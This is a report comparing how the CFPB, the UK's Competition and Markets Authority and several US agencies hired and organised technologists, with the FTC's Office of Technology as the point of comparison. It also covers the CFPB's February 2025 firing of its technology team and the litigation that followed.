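The FTC's need for technologists was growing. By October 2026 the agency was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and took the position that companies can be liable for what their autonomous AI agents do, as Zweifel-Keegan explained in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. To apply that principle, investigators have to reconstruct an agent's actions from technical records and work out which safeguards the company could have used.

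## How the CFPB and other regulators staffed the same work

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) began placing technical staff in its case teams in February 2022, a year before the FTC opened its Office of Technology. Congress created the bureau after the 2008 financial crisis to police consumer financial products such as mortgages, credit cards and payment apps. Its enforcement staff investigate and sue companies, much as the FTC's do. Its supervision staff also routinely examine the records and systems of banks and other financial firms, even when no one suspects a violation. The FTC has no equivalent program, so its technologists usually examine a company's internal records and systems only after the agency has opened an investigation or a study.

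Two people from the FTC built the CFPB's program. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner, became the bureau's director in the fall of 2021. On October 13 the bureau announced that Erie Meyer would be its chief technologist, according to MeriTalk's *Erie Meyer Returns to CFPB as Chief Technologist*. Meyer had spent almost three and a half years at the FTC, including as technology adviser to Chopra and as chief technologist, and had also been a founding member of the CFPB's technology and innovation team. The FTC lost its chief technologist in the same year it was advertising for more technical staff.

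### What the CFPB's technologists did

The 2022 pilot put data scientists into supervision and enforcement teams. That July, Meyer announced in the CFPB's *Technologists wanted* that the program would expand to designers, product managers and engineers. The bureau wanted about 25 of them, according to Nextgov's *CFPB expands technologist hiring program* (2022).

Meyer matched each kind of specialist to a problem. Designers would look for "dark patterns," screens that steer people into choices they did not mean to make. Data and product specialists would examine the models lenders use to decide who gets credit, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination. Software engineers would look for weaknesses in the old mainframes that many financial institutions still use, and help hold firms responsible when a system failure harmed customers.

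By March 2024, CFPB technologists were taking part in examinations, investigations and other proceedings, according to the *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra and Chief Technologist Erie Meyer*. Their work included checking how lenders used algorithms and AI. The bureau also published research on chatbots in customer service and on the short-range wireless technology behind tap-to-pay.

Former CFPB staff described casework more concretely to Lauren Feiner for her Verge report, *The technology team at financial regulator CFPB has been gutted*. Companies under investigation would claim that producing certain data was impossible or too burdensome, and a technologist who understood databases could tell whether that was true and push back. Another former employee said that people who had built similar products knew where useful evidence was likely to be. Nguyen wanted technologists to give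 FTC lawyers the same help with information requests.

There is little evidence of how much difference the CFPB's technologists made. Context, a news outlet, noted that after the hiring began, the bureau issued multimillion-dollar orders against Apple and Goldman Sachs, the money transfer company Wise, and Block, which runs Cash App. The bureau had hired the technologists to understand these kinds of companies, but the reports do not separate their work from that of the lawyers and examiners. Most of the detailed accounts come from the bureau itself or from people who had just lost their jobs there.

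### How the program compared with the FTC's

| | CFPB | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of technical team | About 20 (February 2025) | About a dozen in the Office of Technology (June 2024) |
| Share of all staff | About 1.2% | About 0.9% |
| Position in the agency | Inside supervision and enforcement teams | Central office that sends people to the bureaus |
| Top advertised salary | $170,560, $214,923 or $240,000, depending on level | $191,900 |
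| Length of appointment | Two years, extendable to four | Two years, extendable to four |
| Source of money | Federal Reserve | Yearly appropriations from Congress |

The difference in size may not be real. The CFPB's share is based on an assumed workforce of 1,700, the figure Context used. The FTC's count of a dozen technologists may leave out those in its bureaus. If the total were 22, the FTC's share would have been higher than the CFPB's.

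Pay probably affected hiring, but mainly for senior roles. The CFPB's 2022 pay limit for senior technologists was $48,100 (25%) higher than the maximum in the FTC's later notice, which could matter a great deal to an experienced engineer with offers from private companies. The maximum for the CFPB's lowest advertised level was below the FTC's, so a less senior candidate would not necessarily have earned more at the CFPB.

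Nextgov attributed the CFPB's higher salaries to its funding from the Federal Reserve, but the bureau's pay scale is a separate legal question from its funding. In 2021 a group of Senate Republicans proposed moving the bureau's staff to the General Schedule, the pay scale that covers most federal employees.

The CFPB's funding probably also helped because the bureau did not have to wait for Congress to approve its budget each year, so it could plan a group of 25 hires with some confidence that it could pay them for two years. The FTC had no such assurance. Remote work also let the CFPB recruit engineers who were unwilling to move to Washington.

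The length of appointments cannot explain any difference in recruitment, since both agencies offered the same terms.

The effect of structure is harder to judge. At the CFPB, senior technologists reported to the heads of enforcement and supervision, and the other technologists reported to the senior ones, according to *Hiring technologists to protect consumers*. The chief technologist led the program and met regularly with everyone in it. The FTC chose a centralized team under its own chief technologist. A technologist inside a case team can correct a lawyer's misunderstanding of a product early, while a central office can more easily move a scarce specialist from a privacy case to a merger.

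Each arrangement suited its agency's work, since the CFPB deals with one industry and the FTC covers most of the economy. The arrangements differed less in practice than on paper, because some FTC technologists stayed in the bureaus and the CFPB managed its technologists as one group. There is little reason to think that structure made either agency's jobs much easier to fill.

The FTC mainly wanted senior technologists, while the CFPB also recruited people at the start of their careers. The bureau had an associate technologist level, and in November 2024 it held an online session for recent graduates, according to the CFPB's *Virtual info session* (2024). Some of those jobs involved regulating technology and AI and others building the government's own digital services, so not all of the hires would have joined the 20 or so people working on cases.

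### The dismissals of February 2025 and the court case

Meyer resigned on February 7, 2025. On February 13, the CFPB fired around 20 technologists, three people familiar with the matter told Feiner. The notices went to their personal email addresses at about 7 p.m., 20 minutes after one technologist was locked out of work accounts. A termination letter cited President Trump's executive order on reducing the federal workforce.

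Context put the number at "up to 20." The technologists could not determine the exact number because they had lost access to their accounts, but Meyer said that the bureau had fired all or very nearly all of them. The FTC dismissed staff two weeks later, but its Office of Technology remained.

The team had specialized in technology companies' expansion into finance. Elon Musk, who was then leading DOGE, planned to bring his company X into payments, a market the CFPB oversees. The White House said Musk would step back from any work that posed a conflict of interest.

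On February 14, one day after the technologists lost their jobs, a court order recorded the administration's agreement to temporarily stop firing CFPB staff. In March, a federal district judge issued an injunction against mass terminations. An appeals court then allowed layoffs only after a "particularized assessment" that the bureau did not need the employees to do its legally required work.

In April the bureau tried to eliminate about 1,500 jobs, which would have left around 200 people, according to Engadget's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has cut 90 percent of its employees*. Fortune reported that, according to a court filing by an employee who had worked on the layoffs, the chief operating officer dismissed concerns about the required assessment and said that "all that mattered was the numbers." The courts blocked the cuts.

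In a memo at the time of the attempted layoffs, the CFPB's chief legal officer made mortgages the top priority and gave less importance to digital payments and consumer data, two of the subjects for which the bureau had hired technologists. Under these priorities, the bureau would have had less work for its technologists even with its staff restored.

In March 2026 the Justice Department proposed a smaller reduction. On June 19 the appeals court sent the case back to the district judge without letting the layoffs begin, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026). Reuters described the plan as a cut of about two-thirds, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* put it at around half of the remaining workforce. Both figures may be right if Reuters measured the cut against the bureau's size before earlier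 departures.

The bureau found other ways to shrink. In May 2026 it said it would reassign all its staff to its Washington headquarters, a move Reuters thought was likely to cause resignations. It also ended the remote work that the bureau had used to attract technologists.

In June Trump nominated Brian Johnson, the CFPB's deputy director during Trump's first term, to lead the bureau. Sweet (2026) reports in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* that the agency had been largely inoperable since early 2025. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* that in July a judge approved an agreement between the CFPB and its union to pause the mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a director.

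The Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson's nomination by 13 votes to 11 on September 17. The administration said Johnson would consider whether to go ahead with the layoffs, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). In early December the full Senate had not yet confirmed Johnson, and business groups were lobbying for confirmation, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026).

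The CFPB brought back probationary employees in March 2025, but it is unclear from public accounts whether any of the technologists were among them. Federal Reserve funding had helped the bureau build a technical team without asking Congress for money, but it did not protect the team from the bureau's own leaders.

### The UK's data unit

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which handles both competition and consumer cases, started earlier than either US agency and built a larger team. It launched its Data, Technology and Analytics unit in February 2019. By June 2022 the unit had almost 50 people, according to its founder (Hunt, 2022, *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies*).

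That number covers more kinds of work than the FTC's dozen. It includes behavioral scientists, digital forensics staff (who recover evidence from devices), and eDiscovery staff (who sort through the electronic documents in a case). The FTC had a separate budget line of 38 full-time equivalents for "Litigation Technology and Analysis." If those employees did similar work, counting them with the Office of Technology's staff would bring the FTC's total to about 50 as well.

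Hunt also gave figures for other countries' competition authorities. The table's last row, from Mondaq's *Staffing Up*, covers a different part of the CMA, which enforces special rules for the largest digital companies.

| Unit | Staff | Who the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| France, digital economy unit | 5 (January 2020) | All members of the unit |
| Australia, Strategic Data Analysis Unit | 19 (June 2022) | All members of the unit |
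| Netherlands | About 20 (June 2022) | Data scientists, previously spread across the agency |
| UK, Digital Markets Unit | Just over 60 (early 2024) | Lawyers, economists and project managers as well as data scientists |

Hunt's UK unit generally avoided embedding its staff in case teams, because embedding took a lot of time and most data scientists preferred writing code to attending case meetings. It made exceptions for cases that depended heavily on technology. Three members joined the team investigating Google's plan to end its Chrome browser's support for third-party cookies, which advertisers use to track people across websites.

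The CMA also formed a "technology insight" team it had not planned for, because most data scientists and engineers did not want to work on questions such as how online tracking affects competition. Hunt had assumed they would. The team's members understood the technology but were happy to do research and explain it to others. Hunt considered this kind of expert advice the unit's most valuable work relative to the number of people involved.

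Recruitment was somewhat easier than Hunt expected. The CMA advertised many posts at once, used coding tests, and emphasized the public importance of regulating large technology companies. That message worked especially well with people early in their careers. It was harder to find managers who understood both technology and competition and consumer protection. This suggests that Nguyen's appeal to public service may have been less effective with the senior people the FTC mainly wanted, although Hunt cautioned that the UK's experience might not apply elsewhere.

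The G7 competition authorities' *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025) found that specialized digital and data units were becoming more common and that authorities were increasingly developing their own software tools.

### Other US agencies

Nguyen's launch post also cited the precedents of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, and the Justice Department, which shares antitrust enforcement with the FTC. Nguyen gave no headcount for either, so the comparison supports hiring technologists but does not show how many the FTC needed.

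The Justice Department's Antitrust Division was one of 24 competition authorities that signed a March 2024 statement committing to strengthen technical expertise, according to the FTC. The statement included no staffing total for the division.

Several other US agencies made announcements at the same time. The Federal Communications Commission had more than doubled its staff for privacy and data protection investigations since 2023, according to Nextgov's *Help wanted* (2024). That figure includes everyone working on the investigations, so the added staff could be mostly lawyers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, said it intended to add technical skills but gave no number.

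A more recent example is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and does not regulate companies. In its plan for 2027 to 2032, released on October 16, 2026, the GAO said it would streamline hiring in data science, AI, cybersecurity and emerging technologies (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). The new staff would help it assess how agencies use AI and whether federal AI policies work.

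Will did not report a target for the number of hires or a current total. The GAO has also lost many people from the unit that runs its own computer systems, and the specialists it recruits for audits would not necessarily replace them.
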